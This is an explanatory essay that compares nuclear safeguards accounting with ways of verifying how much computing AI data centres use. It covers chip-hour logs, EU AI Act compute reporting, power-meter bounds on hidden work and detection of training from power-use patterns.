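An operator cannot store unused chip time and measure it later, as a plant can with unused uranium. The unexplained 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore includes capacity that went unused as well as any computation that the operator hid. At the Apollo fuel plant, the material unaccounted for (MUF) was about 0.6 per cent of receipts and led to years of investigation. Here the unexplained share is 60 per cent, and an honest operator could easily have a gap that large.

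AI chips are more like a reactor than a store of uranium, because a reactor's maximum heat output also gave the AEC only an upper limit on what the reactor had produced until the agency knew how hard it had run.

### Why honest chips fall short of their maximum

A chip runs below its maximum speed much of the time because it is waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. When a language model writes an answer, memory speed limits the chip more than its arithmetic speed does, according to Scher and Thiergart. A chip's utilisation is the share of its maximum speed that it achieves. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent.

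The 40 per cent in the example could therefore have come about in very different ways. The chips may have worked on the declared workloads all month at 40 per cent of full speed, which would leave no time for anything else. Or they may have done the same number of declared FLOP by working at 80 per cent of full speed for half the month, which would leave them free for a secret project in the other half.

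One of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose therefore counts chip-hours, the unit in which the industry normally bills for computing. The 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. The inspector estimates how few of these the verified workloads would have needed if the operator had run them efficiently:

chip-hours explained = verified FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

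At 50 per cent utilisation, each chip does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the workloads need about 5.8 million chip-hours. The other 1.4 million chip-hours could have done 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret work. The result depends heavily on the utilisation the inspector assumes.

| Best achievable utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Possible secret work in a month (FLOP) | In twelve months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
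| 50% | 5.8 million | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 60% | 4.8 million | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 80% | 3.6 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 2.9 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

With the same chips and the same log, the operator could have broken the limit of 10²⁶ within a year only if the best achievable utilisation is above about 72 per cent. Baker and colleagues advise inspectors to estimate high, so that an operator with unexpectedly good software cannot gain hidden chip time. But if the estimate is too high, an honest operator cannot account for all his chip-hours. They suggest using figures that others have achieved on similar workloads and, if necessary, helping the operator to reach them. Even then, some honest operators will deliberately run their chips at lower utilisation, because their users want quick answers.

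Repeated operations create another gap between declared and actual computation. During training, a chip often calculates an intermediate result a second time because storing the first one would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator has not lied, because the repeated operations do not make the model larger or train it on more data. But an inspector who could measure everything the chips did would find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than the log accounts for.

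A dishonest operator could exploit this allowance by keeping the intermediate results in memory, claiming that the chips had recalculated them, and using the spare computation for a secret run. In the hypothetical month, a 50 per cent allowance for repetition would raise the explained total from 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the inspector would need evidence that the repetition had happened.

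Baker and colleagues' second method estimates the number of operations performed from physical measurements, mainly of electric power, and limits how many the operator may perform for each useful one. The strictest limit would ban repetition, which would make training considerably less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference normally involves no repetition. For either use, the method can be no more accurate than the power measurements.

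### Counting chips and recounting the past

Chips can be easier to count than loose uranium. Each chip can have a unique identifier, like the serial number on a fuel element, and cameras can show whether anyone removes or swaps a chip. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start verifying chip counts within a year if governments gave them access to the data centres. Inspectors could also compare a chip's performance with a reference chip's, much as AEC inspectors did when they scanned fuel elements.

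Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" that lists the chips, memory and networking equipment in a data centre. The report is based on the itemised list of nuclear material that countries send to the IAEA, which helps it evaluate their material balances. Krawec rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand such reports.

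Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from counting fuel elements. If a fresh fuel element is still in storage with its uranium inside, nobody has made a bomb from that uranium, but a chip can spend a month on a forbidden training run and look the same afterwards.

Missing nuclear material can turn up years later, as it did when the later owner dismantled the Apollo plant. Past computation leaves only traces, such as checkpoints, logs and the model itself, all of which the operator can delete or move. An inspector can rerun a declared workload months later if the operator has kept the files, but cannot rerun an undeclared one.

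Baker and colleagues estimate that a device copying the traffic between chips or servers would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only samples. Users' questions take up far less space, but they may be private, and the paper suggests that operators might keep them for only a few days. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement requires nuclear records to be kept for at least five years. Deleting the questions after a few days protects users, but the inspector must then choose a sample almost at once and cannot return to the questions if a suspicion arises later.

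### Does the chip seller have useful records?

The AEC knew what it had shipped, so a recipient could not safely understate what it had received. A chip seller can provide the same check on how many chips a customer received. If inspectors followed chips from the factory to the data centre, they could compare the seller's list with the chips they counted.

The seller has no record of how the chips were used after the sale. The AEC could measure the burn-up of used fuel when it was returned, but a returned chip holds no similar evidence of its use. The nearest equivalent is to re-run some of the logged computations, which checks only what the operator declared.

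The seller's list would help detect hidden data centres, which an account of the declared ones cannot do. A company's declared chips could all be accounted for while it trained a model at an undeclared site, just as Israel's account could balance without including Dimona. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for hidden data centres, partly because an operator might spread one training run across many small sites.

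Their work also describes a rough equivalent of a seal. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange a great deal of data, while inference can run on a few dozen to a few hundred chips. Inspectors could require a data centre to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with only a slow connection between the groups. The groups could still answer users in text but could not easily train a large model together.

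As with a sealed reactor, the inspector would then not need to know exactly how much work was done. Scher and Thiergart think the necessary equipment largely exists. The limits would make it harder to provide services that use images or video, and could become useless if methods of training over slow connections improve.

Secrecy is a larger obstacle for AI than it was for fuel. An inspector who counts fuel elements learns little that a competitor could use, but an inspector who re-runs part of a training run needs the weights, code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Under both proposals, the re-running would happen in a computing centre that both sides trust and that releases only the result of the check. Scher and Thiergart call such a centre "a tall order" and estimate that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop.

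### Who else could keep a record?

A usage log would be stronger evidence if someone else held a separate record, as the second government did when nuclear material crossed a border. A company that trains a model on its own chips has the only record of the work, but if it rents the chips, the cloud provider also has a bill for the chip-hours. An inspector who found that a provider had billed a foreign customer for 3 million chip-hours could ask the customer whether it had used that many.

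The bill doesn't show what the customer did with the chips, but Baker and colleagues expect a cloud provider to notice a violation sooner than an international inspector would. They suggest that an agreement could require providers to report violations. If a provider failed to report an obvious one, the inspector could take that as a sign that the provider was involved. This works less well when one government controls both the provider and the customer, just as a country's central nuclear records were weak evidence if the government also controlled the plant's records.

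People who use an AI service could keep their own copies of their questions and the model's answers. Baker and colleagues suggest this for large organisations but would exempt small users, who could instead confirm that their use was permitted. One weakness is that users may not notice when a somewhat smaller model than the declared one answers them, so the operator could declare the larger model, run the smaller one, and keep the saved chip time.

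Power companies would also hold a separate record of electricity use. Large AI data centres often have their own electrical substation or a power plant next door, so the supplier's meter could show heavy use in a week when the log lists the chips as idle. The meter reading would include cooling and other equipment, and would not show which workload was running. Baker and colleagues prefer to base the accounts on chips because electricity has so many other uses.

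Large AI projects also involve hundreds of employees, some of whom would know if a log left out a major training run. Baker and colleagues propose that companies routinely send relevant staff to an office the inspectors control, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. These visits would be a useful check on the written records, but a government that chose its staff carefully and told each of them little might still hide the run.

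### What the law requires now

Some AI developers in the European Union already have a legal duty to estimate and report the computation used to train their models. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. Training computation above 10²³ FLOP is one criterion for classifying a model as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

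The European Commission (2025) set out how to estimate the figure in guidelines published in July of that year. A provider can start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × maximum speed × utilisation

One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a maximum speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second and the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35 per cent, it would be about 4.6 × 10²³.

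A provider can also estimate training computation from the model. For many large language models, the computation is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens would take about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. An auditor with access to the provider's records could calculate the figure both ways and ask about any large difference, just as the AEC compared a reactor's power record with its burn-up. The data for both calculations would still come from the provider.

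The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, in the provider's best judgement, and the provider is expected to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the notification threshold. The AEC's 1973 rules held the limit of error on a plutonium balance to 0.5 per cent, but AEC licensees were measuring material they already had, while an AI provider may have to estimate its compute before training ends.

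The guidelines also leave out much of the work that chips do. Providers need not count repeated operations that save memory, so a run with 8 × 10²⁴ useful FLOP stays below the threshold even if the chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁵. They also need not count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of certain helper models. These exclusions make sense for a figure meant to describe one model's capabilities, but they would leave large gaps in an account of a data centre, because all of this work takes up chip time. Under this rule, the invented operator above might report one model of 10²⁵ FLOP and have no reason to explain the rest of the month's computing.

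The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Act lets the Commission request information, evaluate models and, since 2 August 2026, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

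## How much computing could go unnoticed?

In the invented example of 10,000 AI chips, the log left 60 per cent of the chips' capacity unexplained. A nuclear accountant could judge such a gap against a limit of error, but the inspector had no equivalent. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters. The inspector could use the readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed, or to check whether the pattern fits the declared work. Researchers tested both ideas in 2026, and the meters were much better at showing what kind of work a chip was doing than how much.

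### Why electricity gives only a loose bound

Every U-235 atom that splits releases nearly the same energy, but the energy a chip needs for one operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide a chip's electricity use into overhead, which the chip draws even when it does no arithmetic, and the energy for each operation. The energy per operation depends on the number format (how many bits represent each number), the data, where the chip stores them, and the supply voltage.

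They measured these effects on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The chip multiplied large grids of numbers, which is the main calculation in AI models. The number of operations can be calculated exactly from the size of the grids. They tested 60 combinations of number format, data and storage.

| What changes | Ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
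| Data values | 1.9 |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not a measurement) |

Data values affect energy use because a circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1, and varied numbers cause more switching than a long run of zeros. The most energy-intensive combination used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the least intensive used 0.79. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

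The range is narrower if the inspector can confirm the number format. In a 16-bit format common in AI, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the same amount of electricity could still power about twice as many operations in one case as in another.

The overhead also varied with the state of the chip. The A100 drew 62.9 watts when cold and idle, and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. An inspector who weighs uranium powder can subtract the weight of the can, but there is no single overhead figure to subtract from a chip's power draw.

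### The largest amount that a meter cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues summarise this uncertainty in one number, β:

β = largest hidden computation consistent with the power reading ÷ declared capacity of the machine

The capacity is the most the chip could compute in the period using the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the chip could have done extra work equal to 10 per cent of its capacity, and the electricity reading would still be consistent with the declared work alone. β can be greater than 1 because chips do some simple arithmetic faster than arithmetic in the declared format.

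Energy and time both limit the hidden work, and β is the smaller of the two limits:

β = min [ (h(r₂ − r₁) + w) / r₀ , (1 − h)γ ]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation. The overhead adds an uncertainty w, the width of its range divided by the chip's top speed. The lowest energy per extra operation is r₀, and γ is the ratio of the chip's speed in its fastest arithmetic to its speed in the declared format.

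For the A100, r₂ − r₁ is 1.09 picojoules, w is 0.13, r₀ is 0.51 and γ is 2. If the declared work uses 40 per cent of capacity, as in the invented example, the energy limit is (0.4 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.11. The time limit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so β is the smaller of the two, 1.11. At the worst value of h, β is 1.16. A meter reading alone would rule out very little, because the hidden work could exceed everything the chip could do in its declared format.

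The formula gives an upper bound because it sets each unknown to the value in its range that leaves the most room for hidden work, and perhaps no real run could combine all of those values. The team therefore also ran a schedule on an A100 that included undeclared work. The undeclared work came to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity, and the total energy stayed within three standard deviations of the average for an honest run. The formula allows 72 per cent for the same amount of declared work. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

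These figures assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm what work ran, so an inspector would still have to re-run parts of the logged work.

β differs from a limit of error because it measures what the inspector does not know about the chip. A nuclear plant with perfect instruments would have a limit of error of zero, but β is at least 0.41 even with a perfect meter.

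In the experiments, the team measured energy with the A100's own counter, an imperfect meter for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure, and allowed for an error of 5 per cent. A meter on the supply cable would also record losses in power conversion and the electricity used for cooling, which would make β larger.

### What extra knowledge is worth

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β would fall if the inspector knew more. The table applies their results to the invented cluster, which can do 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, and to a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it, apart from the 0.41, which the team measured.

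| What the inspector knows besides the meter reading | β | Possible hidden work in a month (FLOP) | Months to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared number format, calculated worst case | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Declared number format, schedule run on a chip | At least 0.41 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as real language-model work | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 54 |
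| The chip was busy throughout, so its overhead varied less | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 65 |

This is only an illustration, because it extrapolates single-chip results to 10,000 chips. The team did not derive a bound for many chips that share a power supply, and called this an open question. The team's β also counts all arithmetic operations, including integer ones, which are not FLOP.

Hidden work could pass the threshold within a year at 0.41 but would take more than five years at 0.059, so the meter's usefulness depends on which figure applies. Counting chip-hours, as in the earlier example, left between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month unexplained, depending on the utilisation the inspector assumed. The power reading therefore improves on the lower of those figures only under the strictest conditions.

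Those conditions are hard to meet. Re-running the declared work on the inspector's own chips helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, because voltage, and therefore energy per operation, changes with clock speed. No method for checking clock speed is ready for use, and without one β stays at about 1.

The nearly fivefold fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from a different assumption about how much energy the hidden work uses. The team got the value of 0.51 picojoules per extra operation by multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. They then measured parts of a real language model, where each extra operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. An inspector may reasonably expect hidden work to be useful, but the team did not claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

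Even 5.9 per cent is about two to three times the 2 or 3 per cent that nuclear specialists quoted in the 1960s, and nearly twelve times the 0.5 per cent that the AEC set for plutonium in 1973. The percentages have different bases, because β is a share of what a chip could do rather than of a measured quantity. But in both cases, a fixed percentage allows more to go unnoticed as the total grows. With 100,000 chips instead of 10,000, a β of 0.059 would allow 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work a month, and the total could pass 10²⁶ in the seventh month.

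### Matching the current to the declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that uses the pattern of a chip's electricity use instead of the total. The inspector records the current the chip draws during permitted work, then monitors the same chip for differences from that recording, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work. Earlier studies fitted programs to labelled examples of training and other work, and identified training with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy. Such programs have to work on chips other than those they were fitted on, and they are less accurate against some kinds of disguised training.

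Kimpson clamped a coil around a supply cable of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and measured the current about 200,000 times per second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours over 62 runs, in which the chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters, did calculations unrelated to AI, or sat idle. Reading users' questions, writing answers and sitting idle counted as permitted work. A statistical program scored each five-second stretch by how much it differed from the recordings of permitted work, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches scored above a threshold.

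The recordings from the test day contained hidden training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The program detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The detection result is good but slightly overstated. In 47 of the 188 episodes, the alarm was already on when the training began, probably because of the previous episode, and Kimpson counted these as detected. The median delay is calculated from the other episodes.

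The false alarm rate is much less certain. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came while it was idle. It wrote answers for less than half an hour without an alarm, but a test that short is consistent with a rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour. The invented cluster has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so one alarm per 8.8 hours would produce about 800,000 alarms. An inspector would probably combine the evidence from many chips, but even a rate a thousand times lower would leave 800 alarms a month to investigate.

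An alarm also shows only that the chip did something other than the declared work. When the H200 did ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but is not itself a finding that anyone broke the rules. The same is true of a MUF above its limit of error.

Inspectors would have to record permitted work over several days. In a smaller test, Kimpson took about four minutes of recordings from a single run. The check then flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that run and 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would soon notice if they left out a permitted kind of work. When Kimpson omitted idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of it. But the check can also fail without warning if the reference recording is unsound. Kimpson therefore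 recommends that inspectors control how the recording is made and later test the monitor with work that should set it off.

The experiment covered one chip, one small model and three kinds of permitted activity. A company that serves many models would have to record far more, and Kimpson did not test how the overhead of recording would grow.

### From one chip to a data centre

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts continuously, which the power company can see, but that load alone does not identify it as an AI site.

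The rhythm of a site's power use may also reveal AI training. When many chips train one model together, they repeat a cycle of calculating and exchanging results about once a second. Their power use falls by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that looks for this rhythm in a site's total power use and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

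The program was tested on simulated sites where most of the power went either to one large training run or to answering users. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the program detected it in at least 96 per cent of five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the program detected the training in only 33 per cent of recordings.

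A month has 8,640 five-minute periods, so a 1 per cent false alarm rate would mean about 86 false alarms a month at a single site. When the team combined the results over a whole day, the program raised only 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

This kind of check could be easier on a cluster than on one chip. A single A100 has no other chips to wait for, and its rhythm changed its power use by only about 0.4 per cent. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the shared rhythm adds up to 10,000 times that of one chip, but the independent fluctuations add up to only about 100 times, because they partly cancel, as independent weighing errors do.

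The amount of work is probably harder to estimate on a cluster, because the inspector has to estimate how much of the site's power goes to cooling and network equipment and subtract it. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping errors small might require a sensor for every chip, which could mean millions of sensors. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

The evidence for whole clusters still comes only from simulations. The team based its model of training on published measurements, but wrote its own model of how a site uses power when answering users and had not checked it against real recordings. Companies keep their measurements of whole sites private. The team planned to record real training across many chips with an outside meter, but did not yet have the equipment. The real false alarm rate could therefore be quite different from the simulated one.

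### Which errors average out?

Random error matters little for a power meter. In the A100 experiments, eight repeats of one ten-second run each used about 1,291 joules, with a spread of about 4 joules, or 0.3 per cent. If errors like these are independent, the random error in the total for a month of ten-second periods is less than a thousandth of a per cent.

Uncertainty about the energy used per operation acts like a systematic error. If the inspector assumes 2 picojoules and the real figure is 1.5, the inspector undercounts operations by the same proportion at every reading, and observing for longer does not reduce that proportion. The amount of work that could be hidden grows in proportion to time, as the error from a badly calibrated scale does over many balance periods.

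A fuel plant can test its scale against a known weight, and re-running the declared work is a similar check for chips. But a scale usually reads wrong because of a fault, while a chip's operator can change the result by choosing a different number format, data or clock speed. The closest nuclear case is estimating a reactor's plutonium production from its heat, because the ratio between the two depended on the reactor's design and fuel. Inspectors could narrow that uncertainty by studying the reactor, but an operator can change how a chip runs from one minute to the next.

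The chip's own counters of activity, clock speed and energy correspond to the reactor operator's power meter. The chip's operator controls the hardware and software that produce these readings, and tamper-resistant versions do not exist yet. An outside meter would belong to the inspector, as the gamma-ray spectrometer did on the AEC's visits, but it would have to stay in the operator's building between visits. Tamper-proof reactor instruments had the same problem in the 1960s. The experiments have not tested tampering by an operator, since the values of β came from the A100's own counter, and Kimpson controlled both the chip and the coil in the H200 experiment.

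### How much ran, and what kind

Nuclear inspectors had to both weigh and analyze a can of powder to find how much U-235 it held, and computing also needs two checks. The total energy used sets an upper limit on how much computing was done, but does not show whether it was training. The pattern of current a chip draws can show that it did something other than its declared work, and the pattern of a site's power use over time can point to training, but neither gives the number of operations.

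The difference matters most if an agreement permits some training. Suppose it bans only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A permitted run would produce the same kind of rhythm as a forbidden one, so detecting the rhythm would not reveal a violation. According to the study of data-centre power, the inspector would also have to find out how large the run was, and total energy puts only loose limits on its size.
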